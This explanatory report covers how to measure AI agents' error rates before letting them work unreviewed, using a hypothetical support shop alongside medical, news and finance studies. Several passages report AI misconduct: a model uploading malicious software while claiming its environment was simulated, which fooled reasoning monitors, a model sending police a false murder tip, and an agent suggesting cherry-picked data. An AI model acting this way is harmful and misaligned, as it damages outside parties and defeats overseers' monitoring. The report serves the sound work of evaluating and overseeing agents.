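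Graders can also miss errors by trusting an agent's stated reasons. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested AI monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They caught the other three incidents but missed this one because they accepted the claim about the simulation. The shop can lower this risk by giving its grader the thread and the agent's output but not the agent's explanation.

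AI graders also tend to favour longer answers and, when comparing two, the answer in a particular position. The shop can test for position bias by swapping the order and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Correcting a grader with a human sample

A grader with known faults can still save work if staff judge some of the same tickets. Suppose it judges all 2,000 tickets in a week and marks 90 as wrong, or 4.5%. Staff then judge a random 200 of them and find that the grader marked five correct tickets as wrong and missed two errors. False alarms therefore raised its error rate by 2.5 percentage points and misses lowered it by one point, so the corrected rate is 4.5% − 2.5% + 1%, or 3%.

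On average, this removes the grader's bias, however bad the grader is, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. In this example, staff found six errors in their 200 tickets, which is also 3%. Their own count is slightly more precise than the corrected one because the grader disagreed with them on seven tickets. Roughly, the correction is worthwhile only if the grader disagrees with people less often than the agent makes errors. For an agent with a 1% error rate, the grader would have to disagree with people on less than about 1% of tickets, which is a high standard.

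Staff can get more from the grader by using its marks to decide which tickets to check. They might check all 90 marked tickets and find 40 real errors, then check a random 300 of the 1,910 that the grader passed and find three. That 1% error rate suggests that the grader missed about 19 errors among the tickets it passed. The total is then about 59 errors in 2,000 tickets, again 3%, and the grader's detection rate is 40/59, or 68%.

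Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the tickets the grader passed. Three errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6%, or about 49 missed errors, which puts the upper confidence bound on that week's error rate at about 4.5%. Staff would have got nearly as good a bound by judging 390 random tickets without the grader. But they would have found only about a dozen errors instead of 43, and the extra examples help whoever has to fix the agent.

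Checking only the tickets the grader marked would be a serious mistake, because it would remove false alarms from the record but find none of the errors the grader missed in the 1,910 tickets it passed. The correction also applies only to the grader as it was when staff checked it. A new model or a reworded prompt requires a new human sample, since the calligraphy business found that sensitivity could vary widely even when the prompt stayed the same.

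### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers miss is to plant errors in the outputs they review. A colleague alters some of the outputs the agent got right, for example by deleting the last development from a summary, inventing a receipt or moving a safety complaint to "delivery". The reviewers judge these along with the ordinary tickets, without knowing which are which. The colleague then counts how many planted errors they found and removes the altered tickets from the agent's record.

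A handful of planted errors is too few to measure the detection rate reliably. If reviewers find 60% of the planted errors, the next table gives the lowest detection rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. A cautious team would use this lower rate to set the length of its clean run. The run lengths are rounded.

| Planted errors | Found | Detection rate is at least | Clean run, 5% tolerance | Clean run, 1% tolerance |
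|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 30% | 195 | 990 |
| 20 | 12 | 39% | 150 | 760 |
| 50 | 30 | 47% | 125 | 630 |
| 100 | 60 | 51% | 115 | 580 |
| 200 | 120 | 54% | 110 | 550 |

Planted tickets also take time to review. The total number of tickets to review, including the clean run, is smallest if the shop plants 20 to 50 errors for a 5% tolerance, or 50 to 100 for a 1% tolerance. Overall confidence is then at least 90%, rather than 95%, because either the detection estimate or the clean run could be misleading.

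Those numbers give one detection rate for all errors. If the shop wants separate rates for misfiled tickets, hallucinations and omissions, it needs about that many of each. With limited time, it should probably start with omissions, which are the easiest to miss.

The shop also has to keep planted errors rare. If it mixed 50 of them into 125 ordinary tickets, more than a quarter of the tickets would be wrong, and reviewers would soon be checking much more carefully than usual. At one planted error in every 20 tickets, 50 errors require 1,000 reviews, or about 17 hours. Planting a few every week therefore makes more sense than running a single large test, and it also shows whether detection is falling. Unlike the agent's results, the reviewers' detection rate can carry over to a new version of the agent if that version makes similar mistakes.

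Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because people who plant errors in a summary tend to make them obvious. The measured detection rate then overstates how well reviewers catch real errors. The best test material is the agent's real errors that an earlier reviewer missed and someone found later. Even these exclude errors that nobody has found, so the shop should treat the measured rate as optimistic.

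The same test costs much less to run on AI graders. A grader that judges each ticket separately doesn't catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the shop can test it on several hundred planted errors in an afternoon.

### Errors that surface late

Some errors are discovered only after the trial would have ended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes a Claude model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the form belonged to the Philadelphia police and that the model used it in July to send an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which relies partly on TechCrunch, dates the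 tip to 18 July and its discovery to 28 September, 72 days later. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. A reviewer who checked the run only against those prohibitions might have passed it.

Another error took Anthropic about seven months to find. The company first had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached outside systems, but the search left out a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a break-in from January. Planted errors wouldn't have revealed the gap unless someone had put them in the missing set, because a detection rate covers only the material that reviewers or graders look at. The shop would have the same problem if tickets from its mobile app never reached the error record.

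Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four shows, at 95% confidence, only that the search detects at least 47% of such incidents (0.05^(1/4)). The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because Anthropic knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

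In the shop, a summary can look correct until the customer writes back a month later, so recent summaries will seem more accurate than old ones. If half of the errors that are eventually found come to light within four weeks, a known error rate of 1% among four-week-old tickets suggests an eventual rate of about 2%. The shop can use its older tickets to estimate the share of errors found within four weeks, and it can wait a few weeks after the last ticket of the trial before making its decision.

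The shop also has to decide in advance what to do about a promotion it has already made if an error turns up later. If one of the 59 tickets in a clean run turns out to be wrong, the upper confidence bound rises from 5% to about 8%, even if the reviewers caught everything else, and the record no longer supports the permission the shop granted.

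## Error counts from read-only systems in use

Few people have published error counts from AI agents at work. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* lists 103 studies that tested medical agents mainly on standard question sets, 38 that used simulations, 30 that used old patient data and only six pilot deployments. Detailed counts do exist for some simpler systems that write medical notes, answer questions about the news or advise clinicians. The people who made those counts had to decide what an error was and whose judgement to trust, and the shop faces the same decisions.

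### Comparing the agent with what staff did

In shadow mode, the shop can check the agent's work against staff decisions with little extra work, because staff handle every ticket anyway. When a ticket arrives, the agent stores its category, summary and proposed action where staff can't see them. After staff close the ticket, software compares the agent's category with the one they used, and the proposed action with what they did. A reviewer still has to check the summaries, since staff don't normally write their own.

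Staff have to stay unaware of the output until the ticket is closed, or they may simply follow it.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, an article on using AI to choose heart drugs, recommends locking the model before a silent trial so that all the results come from one version. It also recommends recording delays, missing data and how often the model is run on patients it doesn't support. At the shop, the equivalents would be tickets that time out, lack an order number or are in a language the agent doesn't support, such as Dutch.

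Besides the change of file format, Kwong and colleagues found in the Toronto silent trial that the new patients differed from the old ones in age and in which kidney was affected. The corrected model still performed well on two separate groups of new patients. They checked its predictions against whether each child went on to have surgery.

### Why staff decisions are an imperfect answer key

Whether a child has surgery depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes as well as the condition of the kidney, so a model can assess the kidney correctly and still be counted as wrong.

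The shop would have the same problem. Suppose every ticket has two possible outcomes, refund or no refund. The agent proposes the wrong one on 2% of tickets, staff choose the wrong one on 4%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on

0.02 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.98 = 5.8% of tickets.

In a week of 2,000 tickets, the agent and staff disagree on about 117. The agent is wrong in about 38 of these and staff in about 78. If the shop treated every staff decision as correct, it would record an agent error rate of 5.8%, nearly three times the true rate of 2%, and might reject an agent that makes half as many mistakes as its staff. Even a perfect agent would appear to be wrong 4% of the time, because staff are wrong on 4% of tickets.

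Someone therefore has to judge the disagreements, preferably without knowing which answer came from the agent. At a minute each, that takes about two hours a week. This review misses tickets on which the agent and staff make the same mistake. If their mistakes were independent, there would be only one or two of these tickets a week, but there may be more, because both may overlook the last line of a long email and an agent tuned on old tickets may repeat the staff's usual mistakes. The shop therefore also needs to check a random sample of the tickets on which they agree.

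A trial in Kenya shows how misleading it can be to judge an AI system's advice against human decisions. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. About half had help from a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read the patient's record as the officer filled it in and returned advice with a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a critical concern. The officer could follow or ignore the advice.

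A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts. They rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate. That makes 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

The officers followed the advice fully in 195 of these cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. If the researchers had scored the system against the officers' decisions, it would have got 20%, or 77% with partial agreement counted as correct. The physicians rated 92% of the same advice safe or mostly safe. They judged the officers' choice to follow or ignore it clinically unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

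Those 1,000 cases weren't typical, because a red alert appears only when the system detects a serious problem in what the officer has entered. The officers' decisions would probably have been more reliable in ordinary consultations. But in a shadow trial, the shop learns most from the tickets where the agent and staff disagree, and it can least assume that staff were right on those tickets.

The shop could instead wait for outcomes, such as whether the customer complains again. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on testing medical AI, suggests measuring an early outcome in silent trials that correlates with the one that matters. But outcomes depend on what staff did. If the agent proposed a repair and staff sent a refund, the shop never finds out whether a repair would have satisfied the customer.

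### A rate per sentence or per note

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 notes that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. Most of the consultations were mock, so this was a test on realistic material rather than a count from live use. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which was developing a product to write such notes.

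Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those were major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were relevant but missing from the notes, and 286 of these omissions were major.

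The share of notes with a hallucination could be far higher than the share of sentences, because the notes averaged 29 sentences each. If each of the 191 hallucinations was in a different note, they affected as many as 42% of notes, and the major hallucinations alone affected 19%.

The two percentages also have different denominators. The hallucination rate is measured against the notes and the omission rate against the transcripts, which were almost four times as long. The doctors therefore found nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate. A good note also leaves out much of a conversation. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, because 44% of them were major, compared with 17% of omissions. That is true of a single error, but the notes had more than three major omissions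 for every major hallucination, so a doctor who relied on them would encounter major omissions more often.

The 1.47% hallucination rate combines 18 experiments, most of which tried different prompts or ways of producing the note, so it doesn't describe any one version of the system. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, which produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, with slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions.

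One of the best versions had no major omissions in 25 notes. By the formula for a clean run, that rules out only major omission rates above about 11% of notes. The researchers also singled out this version after seeing the results, so some of its success may be luck.

An average quality score doesn't show how often outputs receive low ratings. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated notes for patients leaving the emergency department on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's notes averaged about 4.5 for correctness and the physicians' notes 4.9, but 8.7% of the ratings for the model's notes were 3, compared with 1.3% for the physicians'. The shop can't compare an average of 4.5 with a tolerance of 2%, so its reviewers need to record whether each output is acceptable.

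### Strict and loose definitions

The largest of these counts comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. An accuracy issue counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other criteria used a similar standard.

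| What counts as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, however small | 81% |
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Significant problem with sources | 31% |
| Significant inaccuracy, including in quotations | 20% |
| Significant lack of context | 14% |

Someone could quote any of these figures as the error rate for the same answers. The choice of definition also changes how the assistants compare. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, and the others in 30% to 37%. Most of that gap comes from sourcing. On accuracy alone, the rates for all four were between 18% and 22%.

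For the shop, a wrong statement about an order matters more than a missing link, so the 20% figure is closer to what it would want to measure. Missing context could matter just as much if the missing part is the customer's last message. The shop has to decide which errors to count before the trial, because afterwards each department may quote the figure that suits it. The broadcasters also had an interest in the results, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and the sourcing problems they counted include false claims attributed to them.

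The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later news couldn't make a correct answer wrong. The shop should likewise ignore an email that arrived at eleven when it judges a suggestion made at nine. The project teams also checked every significant issue the journalists reported, which removes false alarms but leaves errors the journalists missed uncounted.

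### Which outputs people check

The 30 news questions weren't equally hard. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. With more questions like the World Cup one, the overall rate would have been much lower for the same assistants and journalists.

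In Kenya, the physicians reviewed only the advice from red alerts, which signal a serious concern, and rated 4.2% of it unsafe. That rate excludes cases where the system showed green and missed a dangerous treatment plan, which may be the more harmful mistake.

The mix of requests also affects error rates for agents inside companies. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff analyse A/B experiments, in which different users see different versions of a product. The agent retrieves results and investigates anomalies, and people decide what to launch. About 45% of requests just ask for results, and 5% are conceptual questions. The paper doesn't give an overall error rate, which would mostly reflect the simple requests.

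They do report that the agent became less reliable in a different setting. In its usual setting, ordinary code calculates every number the agent reports, and a template rejects any report with an empty section. When they had the same agent draft free-form answers for a question-and-answer forum, an AI grader marked noticeably fewer answers correct. An error record from one setting may therefore not apply in the other, even if the model hasn't changed.

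Some of the agent's errors arose in conversations with users. Experimenters usually hope for a positive result, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get one, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. Users sometimes asked it outright to find any seven-day period with a significant effect. Meta now audits completed sessions for this. A shadow trial at the shop wouldn't reveal such errors, because nobody would be talking to the agent. They could appear once staff started asking it to justify closing a difficult ticket.

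Answers also vary from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff checked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many were accurate, but some chatbots presented old information as current, and in a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent. If the shop tests each awkward ticket only once, it can't tell an agent that always gets the ticket right from one that got it right by luck.

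### How many outputs, and for how long

The next table shows the three main counts, with 95% intervals in brackets that assume the outputs are independent. "Serious" means a major error in the medical notes, a significant issue in the news answers, and the worst of the five ratings in Kenya.

| Study | What people judged | All errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 note sentences, for hallucinations | 1.47% (1.3–1.7%) | 0.65% (0.5–0.8%) |
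| Asgari and colleagues | 49,590 transcript sentences, for omissions | 3.45% (3.3–3.6%) | 0.58% (0.5–0.6%) |
| EBU and BBC | 2,709 news answers | 81% (80–82%) | 45% (43–47%) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 1,000 red alerts | 4.2% (3.1–5.6%) | 1.1% (0.6–2.0%) |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 50, but they can't be used to rank the systems because the units, definitions and tasks all differ. Rates from studies of a single task also vary widely, and they can't be used to rank systems either. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only two tested their system on data from elsewhere and only one analysed the risk to patients. The shop can't use these studies to estimate its agent's error rate.

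The intervals are also too narrow. The news study has about 90 answers to each question, and errors tend to cluster on the hard questions. If the intra-cluster correlation were only 0.1, the 2,709 answers would be equivalent to about 270 independent ones, and the interval around 45% would run from about 39% to 51%. The medical notes have a similar weakness, because the researchers compared versions on the same consultations.

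None of these researchers chose the number of outputs to rule out a particular error rate. Asgari and colleagues used 25 transcripts per experiment so that doctors would have time to check many versions. The size of the news study came from multiplying 30 questions by four assistants and 23 groups of journalists, which made 2,760 possible answers. In Kenya, the researchers calculated a sample size for patients but not for the 1,000 alerts. They wanted 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They assumed that these would count as 6,000 independent patients because each officer treated about 90.

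Hospitals often describe silent trials by their length instead. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers systems that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate. Their silent trials lasted two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. These are the lengths hospitals used, not a tested minimum. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that silent trials have received less attention than building models or testing them in formal clinical studies. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announces that review, reports that teams run silent trials in hugely different ways and lack clear guidelines.

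A read-only trial should last long enough to include different kinds of tickets, as well as produce enough outputs to check. The shop receives enough tickets in one day for a run of 59 outputs without an error, and enough in two days for a run of 299. But a two-day record from June would contain no Christmas returns, and it might miss the sale after which half the customers ask about the same discount code. The shop would do better to spread 299 checks over two months than to make them all in a week, and doing so takes no more reviewing time.

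### What people did with the counts

Several hospitals in Taiwan introduced a language model to help nurses write handover notes. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, the model sometimes invented vital signs during testing, such as an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the prompt and required a nurse to confirm every note, but they still considered the risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. They kept it for summarising written reports, where it seemed more reliable.

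They didn't need a precise error rate to decide this, because ordinary software can copy a temperature without inventing one. The same reasoning applies to the shop's order numbers, dates and refund amounts. If software takes these from the order system, the shop doesn't have to check 299 tickets to find out how often the agent gets them wrong.

Tortus used the error counts mainly to choose between prompts. The team dropped the version that extracted facts first without assessing its clinical safety, because it made so many more errors. It produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 for an earlier version. A small sample is enough for that decision because such a large difference is hard to attribute to chance. Showing that the best version is safe enough to use without review would take far more notes.

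The Kenyan researchers also measured treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the system and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers linked none of the serious adverse events to the system. The researchers decided not to extend the trial because detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients. They warn that finding no difference in rare harms doesn't show that care with the system is equally safe.

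The broadcasters used their figures to press AI companies and regulators. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster DW, which took part, adds that they want to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, the EBU was still quoting the 45% figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figure was out of date almost at once, because the journalists had tested ChatGPT when its free version used GPT-4o, and OpenAI had moved that version to GPT-5 before the study came out in October 2025.

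A second round of testing doesn't always show whether a system has improved. The BBC had run a similar test half a year earlier, and among its own answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this 14-point fall (95% interval roughly 6 to 22 points). But the first round used mostly paid versions of the assistants, and the second used free ones. The BBC and EBU also had to choose the later questions further in advance, so fewer of them were about developing stories.

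### The permissions behind the rate

These counts cover only the versions and the kind of work that people checked, and they also depend on what the systems were allowed to do. In Kenya, unsafe advice reached a clinical officer who could ignore it, and officers fully followed the advice in only about one red alert in five. Patients' outcomes therefore depended on the officers as well as the system. If the system had been able to prescribe, its unsafe suggestions could have become prescriptions before anyone could ignore them, and the trial contains no data on what would have happened next.

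The trial also had a permissions problem. A configuration error in the medical records software temporarily gave some officers access to the system when they were supposed to work without it, which affected 45 consultations. The physicians could have rated all the advice correctly and still missed the error, because it affected who had access, not what the system wrote. Similarly, a reviewer who checks proposed refunds at the shop can't tell from the refunds whether the agent's account would also allow it to delete a customer's record.

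## How many expert evaluations it took to release answers without review

Unlike the Kenyan researchers and the broadcasters, who counted errors, Cho and Sun worked out how many checks would justify checking less. They had two language models answer thousands of questions about company finances, then measured how many answers experts would have to judge before an organisation could release others unchecked with at most 5% of them wrong. After 1,000 judged answers, the organisation could usually release none, but after 5,000 it could release about a quarter.

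### The two models and the release rules

The questions come from MultiHiertt, a public benchmark based on financial reports that mix text with several tables. One question asks how fast a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales peaked, so the model has to find the right division and year before calculating the growth rate.

GPT-5.4 mini writes an answer with supporting evidence. An AI grader, the stronger model GPT-6 Luna, scores the answer from 0 to 1 and describes what looks wrong without revealing the correct figure. GPT-5.4 mini then revises its answer, for up to ten rounds. The share of correct answers was 53.6% after one round, 78.3% after two, and 88.7% after ten. If every tenth-round answer had been released without review, about 11% would have been wrong.

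A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the maximum number of rounds the models get. The first answer to reach the score is released, and if none does, an expert takes the question. Cho and Sun tried scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 with limits of one to ten rounds, for a total of 30 rules. A lower score or an extra round can only increase the number of answers released, but it can raise or lower the error rate, so someone has to judge answers to find out which rules are safe.

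### How the method approves a rule

For each trial question, the method picks one of the three scores at random and runs the models until an answer reaches it. An expert then judges that answer. If the answer reached the score in round four, the judgement counts for every rule with that score and a limit of at least four rounds. It doesn't count for rules with other scores, because they might have released a different answer.

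The method approves a rule only if a rule with an error rate of exactly 5% would be very unlikely to do as well on the judged answers.

With 30 rules to test, a bad one could easily pass by luck. Cho and Sun therefore allow at most a 10% risk of approving any rule that breaks the 5% tolerance, and they divide that risk among the rules in advance. Each of the three ten-round rules gets 1.1%, and each of the 27 shorter ones gets about 0.25%. When a rule passes, its share goes to the remaining rules. The method then picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, experts keep all the questions.

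### What 1,000 to 5,000 evaluations bought

Cho and Sun used 7,495 of their 8,495 questions for trials and kept 1,000 to check the results. They ran 30 trials of each size. They report the number of approvals for the smallest and largest trials, and the other approval counts here are calculated from the averages.

| Answers judged | Trials that approved a rule (of 30) | Average share of questions released |
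|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2.50% |
| 1,500 | 8 | 6.45% |
| 2,000 | 14 | 11.45% |
| 2,500 | 18 | 15.00% |
| 3,000 | 21 | 17.50% |
| 4,000 | 26 | 21.67% |
| 5,000 | 29 | 24.17% |

Nearly every trial ended with either no rule approved or approval of the rule that releases an answer once it gets a perfect score within ten rounds. This rule released answers to 25% of the held-back questions. More evaluations mainly raised the chance of approving it, which is why the averages seem to increase gradually.

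About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong at every trial size. The rate barely changes because it is based on almost the same 250 answers each time, three of them wrong. The upper confidence bound is about 3.1%, still below the tolerance.

Cho and Sun also tested six rules that need no human judgements and release an answer after three or five high scores in a row. With a required score of 0.90 or 0.95, the rules released 77% to 87% of questions, but 5.72% to 8.17% of the released answers were wrong. A rule within the tolerance could produce the lowest of those error rates, 44 errors in 769 answers, by chance, but almost certainly not the highest, 71 in 869. Requiring three perfect scores in a row released only 13 answers, and requiring five released one. None of these was wrong, but 13 correct answers rule out only error rates above about 21%.

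Judging answers was the only way to learn that a single perfect score was a useful signal but several scores of 0.95 were not good enough.

### Why 59 became thousands

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5% takes 59 interactions without an error, or 45 at the 90% confidence that Cho and Sun used. Because they tested 30 rules, the perfect-score rule had to meet a stricter standard, a chance of at most 1.1% that a rule with a 5% error rate would pass. That takes 88 correct answers in a row.

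Only about 12% of the evaluations tested the perfect-score rule. Each of the three required scores was assigned a third of the trial questions, but only about a quarter of the questions assigned to 1.00 ever reached it, while more than 80% of those assigned to 0.90 or 0.95 reached theirs.

| Errors among the perfect-score rule's answers | Judged answers it needs | Evaluations needed in total, roughly |
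|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 730 |
| 1 | 128 | 1,070 |
| 2 | 163 | 1,360 |
| 3 | 195 | 1,630 |
| 4 | 226 | 1,880 |

The approval counts fit a true error rate of about 2% better than one of 1.2%. At 2%, the rule would make about five errors in 240 answers, and the method allows only four. This helps explain why the rule was approved in only 14 of the 30 trials with 2,000 evaluations.

If Cho and Sun had known in advance which rule to test, about 240 evaluations would have given it a 90% chance of approval, even with a 2% error rate. They needed most of their evaluations to search for a good rule. A shop could need fewer by using old tickets to choose one rule and then testing only that rule on new tickets.

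Even the long search could save more time than it takes. At one minute per ticket, 5,000 evaluations take 83 hours. Releasing a quarter of the shop's 2,000 weekly tickets without review would save just over eight hours a week, so the shop would recover the time in ten weeks if it didn't change the agent in the meantime.

### Harder questions

Cho and Sun repeated the experiment on 1,676 questions that require several calculations or a choice between tables. The perfect-score rule released answers to 18% of the trial questions, and four of those roughly 270 answers (1.48%) were wrong. With a 5% tolerance, no rule was approved in any trial, even after 800 evaluations. The perfect-score rule probably received about 80 of those evaluations, and it needed at least 88 to be approved, even with no errors. With a 10% tolerance, it needed at least 43, and it was approved in 22 of the 30 trials with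 800 evaluations.

Revision could also produce wrong answers that satisfied the grader. With a required score of 0.90, 13% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 25% of those that first passed later. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) explains that a model that keeps revising against a grader's feedback can find answers that exploit the grader's weaknesses. The perfect-score rule seems to have avoided most of these errors, since only two of the 238 answers that first got a perfect score after round one were wrong.

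A grader that is reliable on first drafts may be less reliable if the agent can keep trying until a draft passes, so reviewers should judge the version the shop would send.

### When the error rate is close to the tolerance

In a simulation with a 10% error tolerance, Cho and Sun varied only the quality of the answers. They looked for the number of evaluations needed for at least a 90% chance of approving a rule that released 90% of the answers without review. If the rule's error rate was 5%, five points below the tolerance, 600 evaluations were enough. If it was 9%, one point below, 16,300 were needed. Reducing the gap to one-fifth therefore required about 27 times as many evaluations, close to the 25 times expected from the inverse-square law.

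Their proof that no cleverer method can avoid this growth compares two imaginary companies whose models write the same answers and whose grader always gives full marks. At one company slightly too many answers are wrong, and at the other the error rate is safely below the tolerance. Running the models again can't distinguish the two, so only human judgements help. If p is the true error rate, ε the tolerance, δ the risk of approving a bad system and η the risk of rejecting a good one, the number of evaluations n must satisfy

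n ≥ K(1 − η, δ) / K(p, ε), where K(u, v) = u × ln(u/v) + (1 − u) × ln((1 − u)/(1 − v)).

K(u, v) measures how easily someone could tell an event with probability u from one with probability v. When p is close to ε, K(p, ε) is roughly (ε − p)^2 / (2ε(1 − ε)), so the number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between p and ε. With a 5% tolerance and both risks at 10%, any method needs at least 360 evaluations for a system with a 3% error rate and 1,560 for one with a 4% error rate.

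Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* when comparing ways for an agent to recover from a failure. When the best option led by 40 percentage points, their test identified it 97.9% of the time with 128 runs of each option. When it led by six points, the test succeeded less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs of each. Their test is cautious, so a more sensitive one would need fewer runs.

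### Where the correct answers came from

Cho and Sun graded answers against the benchmark's answer key rather than having financial experts judge them at work. They found that the benchmark's marking program mishandled minus signs, units and rounding, so they rewrote the marking rules. They then used an OpenAI model to check the results against the original reports, and a researcher settled ambiguous cases. That review changed the marks on 45,275 of the 84,950 answers from wrong to right, and on 190 from right to wrong.

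The review fixed mistakes, including errors in the answer key. But most of the answers counted as correct were counted that way because of the review, and a language model did much of the reviewing. That model, the one that wrote the answers and the one that graded them all come from OpenAI, so they could share a misreading. If the review had wrongly accepted 4% of the released answers, their true error rate would be above 5%.

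Cho and Sun also dropped 377 questions because they couldn't establish a reliable answer. A support desk can't drop its confusing tickets, so its agent would face a harder mix of work.

The guarantee applies only while both models, their instructions and the kinds of question stay the same. It also counts all errors equally, from a rounding error to a wrong sign. The experiment measured only whether answers were right. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' permissions, treats evidence of good analysis as separate from evidence that an agent can act alone. It also accepts results from a test environment as evidence for other environments only under stated conditions.

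### Other ways of deciding when to skip review

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, released answers to competition maths problems when a model's fresh attempts at the same problem agreed with them. They tested 23 release rules on 15 splits of their data. At a 1.5% tolerance, the approved rules released 76.1% of answers on average and stayed within that tolerance on new answers in every split.

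At a 0.5% tolerance, Lee and colleagues could approve a rule in only five splits. With 23 rules and 95% confidence, each rule needs at least 1,224 correct answers in a row to be approved, and ten of the splits had only about 1,160 answers for the test. When they skipped the correction for testing 23 rules, they approved a rule in every split, but error rates on new answers exceeded the limit.

Solving the problem again was a much more useful check than the model's confidence in its own answers. A new attempt matched 80% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones. When asked whether its answers were correct, the model rated 73% of the correct ones and 55% of the wrong ones as correct. The shop could use repeated attempts to check categories and refund amounts, but summaries would be harder to check this way.

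Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied how much of the work of checking agents an AI grader could take over. With an error limit of 20%, the standard calculation let the grader decide 98% of cases in one set of web tasks. But the agents had attempted each task several times, so the results were clustered by task. When Gan and colleagues resampled whole tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the samples instead of the intended 5%.

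After they allowed for this clustering, a small grader they had trained could decide 30% of cases in one set of tool-use tasks and 59% in one set of web tasks, with a 10% error limit. However, it decided these cases by rejecting failed work. It could rarely confirm successful work reliably enough, and the shop would need that confirmation before letting an agent's refund go through.

An agent could also decide when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that it should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error), which is 75% if an error costs four times as much as asking. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them choose whether to act or ask. One model acted about half the time at 53% accuracy, while others still usually asked for help above 90%. Without that information,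 the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and situation. Explaining the costs and giving a model time to reason helped, raising GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. These are older models, but the differences between them are a reason to retest this behaviour after changing models.

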